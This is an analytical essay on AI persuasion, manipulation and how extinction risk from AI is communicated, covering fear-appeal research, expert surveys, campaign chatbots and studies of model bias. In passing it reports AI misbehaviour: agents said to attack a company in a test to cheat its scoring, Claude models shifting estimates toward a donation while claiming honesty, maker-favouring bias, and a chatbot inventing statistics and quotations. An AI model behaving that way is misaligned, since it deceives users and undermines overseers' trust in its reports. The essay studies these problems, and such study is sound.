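Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to pick the most persuasive drafts, so their system could trick people without anyone intending it to. On the indifference account, choosing drafts this way is manipulative even when the winning draft is accurate. That may again seem harsh, but the accuracy would be a coincidence, and would last only as long as accurate drafts remained the most persuasive.

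Klenk suggests looking for indifference by comparing what a system says with what it would have said if it had been trying to reveal reasons. In a simpler version, the chatbot would brief several imaginary legislators who have the same knowledge and responsibilities but different fears. If its estimate of the danger rises and falls with their fears, something other than the evidence is driving it. The test would miss a chatbot that gave everyone the same slanted briefing.

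A definition based on what a system does is more useful here than one based on what it intends, because developers can check it. But it doesn't settle who is to blame. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* stresses that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an algorithm might count as manipulative because its designer took too little care. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* focuses on assistants that subvert people's reasoning in ways that could reasonably be expected to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. That covers much of what people fear from AI companies, but not a chatbot that deceives the legislator purely for her own good.

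### Knowing the listener too well

The tailored briefing depends on a detailed model of the legislator, but building one isn't necessarily wrong, since a good teacher also has a detailed model of each pupil. El-Sayed and colleagues find little process harm in personalisation itself, and say that fitting rational arguments to the listener can even be a responsibility. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to them. Even sound arguments aren't rational persuasion if they're full of technical terms the listener can't follow.

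Susser and colleagues likewise don't make targeting part of their definition of manipulation, so a hidden influence that works on everyone in the same way still counts. But they think targeting makes manipulation more worrying, because an influence aimed at one person's weaknesses is more likely to work. They discuss a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied that it offered tools for targeting advertisements on that basis. If the report was right, only the company's own policies kept that knowledge from being used against the teenagers.

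Whether the chatbot is persuading or manipulating the legislator depends mainly on how it uses what it knows about her. If it knows that she used to run a hospital, it can help her judge the evidence by explaining the bill with an example about medical software. If it uses her guilt about the flood to choose the hour when she is least likely to argue, it makes her judgment worse. Collecting such private details without her permission may also be wrong, but that would be an invasion of privacy even if the chatbot never wrote to her.

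Showing the legislator her profile would help her notice when the chatbot was playing on her fears, but it might not be enough. Klenk cites a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which an employee competes for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. The employee keeps offering the colleague drinks and praising drunkenness, and makes no secret of the reason. The colleague relapses during a stressful time and loses the promotion. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, but even if they are right, knowing about the plan did not protect the victim.

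Forbidding chatbots to form any picture of the listener might not achieve much, because personal data added little to their persuasiveness in experiments. It would also prevent a chatbot from noticing when the legislator had misunderstood the evidence, because it couldn't tell what she believed.

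## Is it manipulative to frighten people about AI?

Most people would dislike a chatbot using fear by playing on a legislator's guilt about a flood. But some statements about AI are frightening even when stated plainly. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. People who believe him have good reason to be afraid. Yet when some developers test a model for manipulation, they count "manipulative cues", a list of tactics that includes appeals to fear. A chatbot that sincerely passed on Hubinger's estimate might do badly on such a test.

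### Fear that follows the evidence

Fear is often useful. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes it as an adaptive response that prompts people to deal with a threat. If a ranger tells a walker that the ice on a lake is only two centimetres thick, and the walker is frightened and turns back, the ranger hasn't manipulated anyone. The fear comes from the thickness of the ice, and would fade if the ranger measured again and found thirty centimetres. If the ranger instead describes how a child drowned in a different lake, the walker may be just as frightened without learning anything about this ice.

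Fear fits the evidence if it would rise and fall with what people learn about how likely and severe the harm is. People whose fear would stay the same whatever they learned are relying on it instead of the evidence.

Real incidents can produce both kinds of fear. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in a test that came to light in July 2026, mainly to find out how the test scored them and cheat on it. An accurate account of this should worry people, because the attack is strong evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. It is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, so anyone who predicts extinction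 has to explain what would kill the survivors.

The blog Noahpinion's explanation is that AI could design a virus that kills "all or most of humanity". But how a virus could kill everyone, rather than most people, still needs explaining. The post also urges readers not to listen to biologists who doubt that such a virus is possible, arguing that experts keep underestimating what AI can do in their own fields. AI's recent successes in mathematics support this argument, but a frightened reader who takes the advice loses one of the best ways to check the claim about the virus.

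Sometimes nobody outside a company can check the evidence behind a warning about AI. In November 2026 the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this the most influential new evidence behind a wave of urgent warnings, but Anthropic redacted the most important data because it might have helped competitors. The warnings may be right, but for now the public has to take them largely on trust.

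### What frightening messages do

Since the 1950s, health researchers have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to scare people into following a recommendation. The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, by the communication researcher Kim Witte. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that, in this model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They then judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

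In Witte's model, people who see little threat ignore the message. Those who see a serious threat and a workable response try to control the danger, for example by getting a vaccine. Those who see a serious threat but no workable response try to control their fear instead. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* links this to reactance, which means resisting a message because it feels like pressure. If Witte is right, the same warning about AI might lead a legislator to draft a bill and a bus driver, who sees no way to act on it, to dismiss it as science fiction.

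*Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, people who received a fear appeal moved 0.29 standard deviations further towards its recommendation than people who received a less frightening message or none (about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 30). Someone who received the fear appeal would score higher than someone who didn't about 58% of the time.

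Frightening messages had a larger effect when they told people what they could do, and when they recommended a single action instead of a repeated one. Fear would therefore probably work better for a campaign that wants a vote on one bill than for one that wants people to stay worried for years.

Researchers still dispute whether frightening people can backfire. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the meta-analysis, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that the team could not identify any circumstances in which it does. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* says that fear appeals work on average but can make people deny the risk or stop paying attention, perhaps especially those most at risk. Both could be true, since fear appeals can work on average even if some people react badly.

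There is also less evidence about behaviour than about attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured what people did. In that study, adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

All this research is an uncertain guide to warnings about AI. A smoker can quit, but nobody can individually opt out of human extinction.

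### When is it fair to frighten people?

A fear appeal can be wrong even if it works. Public health ethics usually asks whether the expected benefit justifies the distress, and whether a gentler message would work as well. A gentler message might sometimes be enough. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the disadvantages of not preventing it. It also reports an objection to any deliberate use of fear in campaigns. *Appeal to fear in health care* takes a more moderate view, and notes that researchers have recommended caution since 1953, when an experiment found that anxious listeners may become hostile to the speaker or play down the threat.

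Climate communicators face a similar choice. Glessmer (2024), who teaches sustainability, concluded from the meta-analysis that a warning should describe concrete personal harm and stress what individuals and groups can do about it. This advice is about what works, but it also matters ethically, because a warning that offers no action frightens people without helping them respond.

By these standards, frightening a minister who can change the law is easier to justify than frightening a teenager who asks a chatbot about the future. But health campaigns usually warn about established dangers, such as cancer from smoking. The size of the danger from AI is disputed, so people can't agree on how much distress a warning justifies.

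### What do experts estimate?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from below 0.01%, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Surveys include more people but ask about different things. AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers who publish in leading AI venues how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the 2023 results. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the December 2024 results, which AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026.

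The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study with a much lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of Nordic experts.

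| Who answered | What they estimated | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI disaster killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
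| 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks | IDM |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some said nobody knows enough to estimate | Omni |

The AI Impacts question covers futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses power, so it is wrong to report the answers as the chance that everyone dies. Its wording is also vague. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be as bad as extinction.

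Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and worried people may have been more willing to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. The mean was probably that high in large part because these people had chosen to attend.

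People who ask a chatbot about the risk may not see this disagreement. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, whose average answer was 10.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023. The models' answers probably reflect published surveys and other human writing. Someone who got similar numbers from three chatbots could easily think that experts agreed.

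### Two true sentences

A campaigner could truthfully tell a legislator that half of the researchers who answered the 2024 survey saw at least a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity or permanently disempowering it. An industry lobbyist could cite the same survey and say, also truthfully, that the typical researcher saw a 90% chance that neither would happen.

Comparisons give advocates even more freedom to alarm or reassure. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The campaigner can say that rapid progress makes catastrophe twelve times as likely, and the lobbyist can say that even then there is a 99% chance of avoiding one. Both can even quote the same expert, since Hubinger also said that the risk from today's models is low.

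Quoting only one of these sentences is selective disclosure, and the calming one is no more neutral than the alarming one. A legislator needs both, along with the time span and the spread of opinion. The time span is easy to misreport. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade", but its summary says "this decade", which has only about four years left.

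Low estimates can also mislead people about whether AI needs to be restricted. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggested that some forecasters are optimistic because they expect governments to restrict AI. If so, a lobbyist who cites their optimism to oppose restrictions is relying on a forecast that assumes them. Another commenter thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for much the same policy. For people who agree, the exact number hardly matters, though they still need to decide whether the true figure might be closer to LeCun's.

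### Informing without persuading

Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Five rules for evidence communication*, propose a stricter standard than avoiding lies. The group, which includes the statistician David Spiegelhalter, wants to help people understand what is known without leading them to a particular decision. Plus' *be clear be trustworthy* lists the rules:

- inform, not persuade
- offer balance, but not false balance
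- disclose uncertainties
- state the quality of the evidence
- inoculate people against misinformation

A message about AI risk that tried to follow them might read like this:

> Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanently take power away from humanity. In a survey in December 2024, the middle estimate was 10%. About a quarter of researchers said 1% or less, and about a quarter said 25% or more. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and nobody can check such estimates against past cases. The 10% covers both extinction and permanent loss of power, though you may see it described as the chance of extinction alone. AI agents have broken into companies' systems during tests, which shows that developers can lose control of them but is little evidence about extinction. Researchers are also split on whether AI should develop faster or slower. We are a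 campaign group, and we want it to slow down.

Some readers would still find this frightening. The rule allows that, because it applies to what the communicator is trying to do, and these readers would be reacting to the evidence and its limits.

One objection is that choosing to speak at all is advocacy. Someone who sends legislators a balanced leaflet about extinction has decided that legislators should think about extinction instead of, say, fake videos. In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. So a leaflet could report every extinction estimate fairly and still give the wrong idea of what worries researchers most.

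The objection shows that nobody can follow the rule perfectly, but communicators can follow it more or less closely. The group can explain why it chose the subject and mention what else worries researchers. A chatbot that answers a question about extinction also has less say in choosing the subject than one that raises it during a chat about holidays.

A deeper objection is that informing people is sometimes too weak. People who expect AI to kill everyone soon think the situation is much like a burning building, where nobody wants a balanced explanation. But in a fire, people can usually see the smoke. When informed people disagree about whether the danger exists at all, trying to alarm listeners instead of informing them takes away a decision they have good reason to want to make themselves.

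The rules can also serve one side of a dispute. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2020) welcomed them as an antidote to what she considered propaganda about Covid-19 and global warming. A demand for balance helps whoever benefits from doubt, which is why the rule against false balance matters. Giving believers and doubters equal weight would misrepresent the evidence on climate change, but it is much harder to say what an accurate balance would be on AI extinction.

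### Are the warnings hype?

Critics of AI companies suspect that the warnings are advertising. A column in Mint argues that AI leaders talk about destruction because it draws attention to the power of their products just before they sell shares to the public. The column adds that such talk makes them look responsible, so governments may let "arsonists be firefighters". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues more broadly that the industry sets the terms of the debate. Enthusiasts and "doomers" both proclaim AI's power, and journalists treat them as the experts while dismissing critics such as the linguist Emily Bender as sceptics.

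Noahpinion replies that AI leaders' fear must be sincere, because they have called for a coordinated slowdown, which would hurt their profits by letting new competitors catch up. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, because a slowdown enforced by governments could also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

The surveys are a better reply. AI Impacts has recorded researchers' concerns since 2016, long before these share offerings, and thinks staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in its sample. Some of the people giving warnings have also left their jobs. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, said the danger was "not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

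A speaker's sincerity or financial motive doesn't determine whether a warning is accurate. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of a recent interview to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. That seems right, since viewers can't see her motives but can ask for evidence that doesn't depend on her motives.

A company could also believe its warnings but choose their wording and timing to influence investors. On the account that defines manipulation as indifference to reasons, this would be manipulative even if every warning were true.

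### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the extinction scenarios are wrong, whatever the motives behind them. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a comment in which he described them as chains of abstract reasoning with one dubious assumption after another. Long chains are indeed weaker than they feel. If a scenario needs five steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has a 3% chance. But if each step has a 90% chance, the figure is 59%, and there may be more than one route to disaster. So the length of the chain isn't enough to dismiss a scenario without an argument about each step.

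Pinker returned to the subject in September 2026 in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20%. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report, Pinker argued that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He also argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

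Alexander answered that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "big" is a vague word, and that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at everything. This is a good reply to the claim that AI can't become generally more capable than people, but it doesn't show that a more capable AI would want to harm anyone.

*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) notes that Pinker has also argued that constant talk of doom does psychological harm. People who think the world is ending may stop trying to improve it. *A detailed critique of one section*, a reply to Pinker on the forum LessWrong, objects that people's feelings have no bearing on whether a risk is real. That is correct, but those feelings do matter to how we talk about the risk. Witte's theory partly supports Pinker, since people who feel helpless may deal with their fear instead of the danger. It also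 suggests telling them what they can do, which is better than keeping quiet about the risk.

Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Many people who fear extinction want the same things. A campaigner among them could therefore win support by talking only about cyberattacks. The message would be calmer and easier to check, but the campaigner would be hiding their main reason for sending it.

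## What happens when chatbots argue about AI risk?

At least two groups that worry about human extinction from AI have put chatbots online to answer people's doubts about the risk. Neither group has reported a controlled experiment, so most of what we know about these chatbots comes from a few user ratings and from arguments in comment threads.

### A chatbot for doubters

Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025) announced a chatbot that argues that AI is likely to kill everyone. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, and to "pill" someone is slang for converting them to a view.) Samin had often explained the danger to people, from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. He could usually tell from their questions what information they lacked, and he would then supply it. The chatbot does this in writing. A visitor types a question or a reason for doubting that AI will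 kill everyone, and a language model answers, using instructions that explain why Samin's group thinks the problem is so hard. Samin judged about a third of the answers "basically perfect".

The chatbot also asks for the visitor's age and profession. It uses them to tailor its explanations, and the group uses them to learn which arguments work on which people. Samin hopes eventually to know what would make a good Super Bowl commercial, and thinks the way to find out is to test many narrow audiences, because an average over everyone wouldn't show who an argument failed to convince.

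He has said that the group is slightly more interested in what convinces people than in what they are curious about, and that it tried hard to limit the chatbot to valid arguments. That limit means the group is choosing among sound explanations, as a teacher does. Without it, the same records would show which mistakes each audience is most likely to fall for.

### Twenty-four ratings

After a message, the chatbot asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". When Samin announced the project, he had 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. In later comments he mentions scores out of ten, which would put the typical rating in the middle of the scale.

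The scale is confusing because one end is about helpfulness and the other is about persuasion. One person who gave a zero explained that they were already convinced, while a couple of AI safety researchers gave good ratings although they presumably had no doubts to overcome. A score is therefore not a reliable measure of whether someone's view changed.

Samin worried mainly about selection, because people who rate an answer may differ from those who close the page. If 1,000 people used the chatbot and 24 rated it, the ratings would not show whether the other 976 were bored, offended or persuaded. The average rating also depended on where visitors came from. It fell after Samin posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already agreed with him, and it was higher among people who had clicked on an advertisement. None of these ratings could show whether anyone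 still held a new view a week later.

### "Lying propaganda bot"

A forum user called titotal asked the chatbot about expert opinion, and all the links it gave were dead. It had also attributed a 69% figure and a quotation to a real paper that contained neither, and titotal called the chatbot a "lying propaganda bot".

Samin replied that a note at the bottom of the page warns about made-up links. He had looked up titotal's conversations and pointed out that elsewhere the chatbot said no survey shows most machine learning experts putting the risk above 50%. In his view, propaganda means misleading statements that benefit your own side, whereas this chatbot makes up plausible numbers when asked for them. Another user answered that propaganda is any communication meant mainly to influence opinion, and that titotal had never claimed anyone programmed the chatbot to lie.

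Samin is probably right that nobody intended the false figure. Nobody in the exchange tried to find out whether the chatbot's errors favour its own side, which is a separate question. Someone could test this by asking the chatbot for a hundred statistics, some helpful to its case and some not, and checking which ones it got wrong. In the meantime, the warning doesn't help readers much, because they learn from it that some links are false but not which ones, and a precise percentage with a quotation and a link looks like the best-supported claim on the page.

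Titotal also asked why anyone should trust the chatbot over the 95% of experts who don't think doom is likely. The chatbot answered that most of them hadn't studied the core arguments, and that people should look at the arguments instead of how many experts hold each view. This is decent advice for someone able to judge the arguments, but most visitors can't, so if they set the experts aside they have only the chatbot's word to rely on.

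A smaller problem with Samin's defence is that he quoted from titotal's conversations to make it. This shows that the people who run the chatbot can read what visitors type, which a civil servant with private doubts about government policy might want to know.

### Five chambers or six

Another user tried agreeing with the chatbot about nearly everything. The user suggested that building advanced AI is like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that people should stop because this is still very stupid. The chatbot kept arguing that all six chambers were loaded.

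Five chambers out of six is a risk of 83%, far above the 10% that the median researcher gave in the December 2024 survey. The user also already supported the policy the chatbot exists to promote. A human campaigner would have asked for a signature and moved on. This is only one anecdote, from someone arguing for fun, but it is what we might expect from a persuader whose task has no defined end.

One of the people behind AISafety.info's chatbot, which answers similar questions, said this is hard to fix because language models don't easily become curious about what a particular person believes. Pushing a model to be curious tends to make it flatter users by agreeing with whatever they say, while pushing against flattery tends to make it stick to the view in its instructions. Samin said his chatbot also sometimes slid into flattery in long conversations. Both faults are bad for rational persuasion,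 because whether the model changes its position doesn't depend on how good the user's reasons are.

Another visitor felt that the site was so plainly trying to convince them that they became wary. They suggested starting with the visitor's own beliefs, as counsellors do in motivational interviewing. Samin thought it would be misleading for the site to claim to care about visitors' opinions. His refusal may not make the site much less persuasive, since in the 19-model study, models that drew out people's views at length were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

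### Keeping the prompt private

When users asked Samin to publish the chatbot's instructions, he refused. He feared that someone could alter them to argue for anything, true or false, and said he shared them only with allied organisations he considered to have high integrity. One commenter objected that almost any useful tool would fail this test. Even if the chatbot argues only in ways that favour the truth, it might still be easy to change into one that doesn't.

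Keeping the instructions secret probably prevents little misuse, because in the experiments described earlier, a short instruction was enough to make a commercial model persuasive. But it also keeps visitors from checking whether the chatbot has instructions to admit uncertainty, or how it is supposed to respond to a good counterargument. They have to rely on Samin's assurance that it argues fairly.

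### Answers with sources

AISafety.info's chatbot, Stampy, makes its answers easier to check by linking to sources. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it searches a curated collection of articles and blog posts on AI safety for passages relevant to the question, then has a language model summarize them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. AISafety.info warns that Stampy will still sometimes make things up, but readers can open the sources to see whether a claim appears there.

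Samin thinks Stampy is good at returning human-written answers but that his chatbot handles unusual questions better. He attributes this to their different goals, since AISafety.info wants a chatbot that can link to sources and he wants a persuasive one. The AISafety.info contributor said Stampy had improved on unusual questions but its answers were too dense for the average reader.

A chatbot that cites real sources can still give an unbalanced answer. Stampy's collection consists of writing on AI safety, so someone who asks why Yann LeCun dismisses the danger may get his critics' account of his views. The answer could be selective disclosure even if every link is accurate, although the reader can at least see where it came from.

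### How many people did the message "convert"?

One commenter suggested that Samin test his chatbot the way the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, had tested news items. People list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, read an article or watch a video about AI risk, and then make the list again. Anyone who adds AI to the list or moves it higher counts as converted. The commenter said conversion rates were typically between 30% and 65%.

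*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first of these studies, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one of ten items. The share who ranked AI higher afterwards ranged from 26% to 64% and averaged 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023. An item from The Economist scored highest, at 52%, and two from Fox News scored lowest, at around 30%. Items from trusted outlets generally did better, but the items themselves also differed, so trust may not be the reason.

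"Converted" is too strong a word. People who have just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will think of AI when asked what might wipe out humanity, whether or not the video convinced them. The studies also had no control group, and this measure counted movement in only one direction. If people answered twice without watching anything, and slight carelessness led 10% to move AI up the list and 10% to move it down, this measure would still count 10% as converted.

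The question works better when people answer it only once. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share of Americans who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls the method rough and doesn't put much weight on the 24%, but a rough method can still show a trend if it stays the same. The latest figure is far below the 73% who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Apparently, many people who agree that AI is a threat when a pollster mentions it don't think of it on their own.

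### Three minutes of reading

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts on AI risk. The whole survey took them about three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences between the texts may be due to chance.

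Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and nobody measured how concerned participants were before they read the text. Afterwards, they reported how it had changed their concern. They could choose "less concerned", "no change", or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so a person who clicked at random would have counted as more concerned 60% of the time. The study is weak evidence that short texts make people more concerned, and it provides almost no evidence of how large the effect is.

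*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured opinions before and after an event at Harvard. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk, and then an interviewer put objections to him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

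Ten people are too few to show that experts resist the argument, and Soares co-wrote the study. If the pattern is real, newcomers may have had more to learn, or they may have been less able to spot weak points. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety.

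### Do extinction warnings move anyone to act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is the wrong subject for a campaign because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. To test this, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall.

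The test ranked six themes, so one had to come last even if all six would have moved people to protest. It didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or did anything. It also used only three messages per theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The result is a good reason for a campaign with one line on a poster to choose jobs over extinction. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which can spend ten minutes on whatever makes extinction seem remote to the user.

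### The missing trial

Researchers could easily run a proper test by repeating the experiments on British policies with AI risk as the subject. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of this kind on extinction risk.

The closest evidence on this question comes from *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), an experiment in which 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading models for about ten minutes on average. Three quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about AI chatbots, including how human-like they should be. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but about 44% of the people who discussed chatbot policy said the conversation had changed their views.

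Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with the results of earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens study balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both, while the control group showed no such pattern. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that ordinary chatbots don't move opinions away from the views people would reach through careful discussion. But the researchers acknowledge that people can reach the same conclusion in very different ways. The chatbots also didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, whereas the deliberative polls had.

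*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, from Google DeepMind, in which 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities. They debated with AI agents, sent an agent to debate for them, and gave their views to a single AI system. Their opinions on policy changed significantly each time, and changed more when they debated themselves than when an agent did it for them. Because everyone was dividing a fixed budget, the experiment can't show whether talking to AI systems makes people more or less worried about AI.

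Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 debates with simulated people. Agents got more of what they wanted when their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Instructions to rely on logic instead of personal stories made no detectable difference. If real debates about AI policy work the same way, agents that write more and cooperate less will have an advantage unrelated to the quality of their arguments.

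At least one large experiment has tested how messages about AI affect support for regulation when there is no dialogue. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that messages about AI's benefits for the environment made Americans less supportive of regulating AI. People who promote AI, as well as those who campaign for caution, can therefore use messages about it to change opinions on policy.

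### What do the companies' own chatbots say?

Most people who ask a chatbot about AI risk will ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, not one built by campaigners. The companies that make these chatbots might want AI to sound safe or, as some critics suspect, dangerously powerful, so their answers could be biased in either direction.

The clearest evidence suggests that the models don't dismiss the risk. The average estimate in Kauk's study was about the same as the latest median from AI researchers, and 88% of answers gave loss of control as the cause. The more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. If companies were training their models to play down the risk of extinction, we would expect their flagship products to give lower estimates. But the models may just be repeating published estimates, since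 nearly a fifth of the explanations in the study referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

Kauk asked about AI in general, but a company has more to lose from criticism of itself. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers more favourably than the other companies. On a scale where 0 is impartial and 1 is entirely favourable to the maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else, the bias was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias.

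These biases are small, though any usable model would have to score far below 1. The companies may have intended them, or they may be a by-product of, for example, training on text written by employees. The newest models from the four companies were the least biased, which may reflect real progress or a better ability to recognise a test.

Bias can also affect forecasts. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mention a possible investment in an AI company. The answer shouldn't depend on the company, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the number. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The comparison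 is a little unfair to Claude, because Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models.

Models also tend to favour AI as a field. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists the models gave, usually in first place. Models also predicted salaries about 10% higher when a job's title was changed to one related to AI and every other detail stayed the same. The real difference was under 3% in the matched jobs studied. A model that exaggerates the rewards of AI could mislead people about whether its benefits are worth the risk. It wouldn't necessarily underrate the danger, though, since many people think AI is both lucrative and deadly.

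In another test, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often revised their estimates until they landed on the side that triggered the donation, while insisting that they were being honest. A model that treated caution about AI as a good cause might raise its estimate of extinction risk in the same way.

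Nobody seems to have checked whether a model's estimate of AI risk depends on what the user would do with it, although the same method would work. Researchers could ask a model for the chance of extinction and tell it, in different versions of the prompt, that a high answer would lead the user to support a safety law, cancel a subscription or do nothing. Until someone does this, a legislator can guard against bias toward one company by asking models from several, much as Finke and Casper advise journalists to do, although this won't reveal a bias that all the models share.

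## How do developers and regulators test for manipulation?

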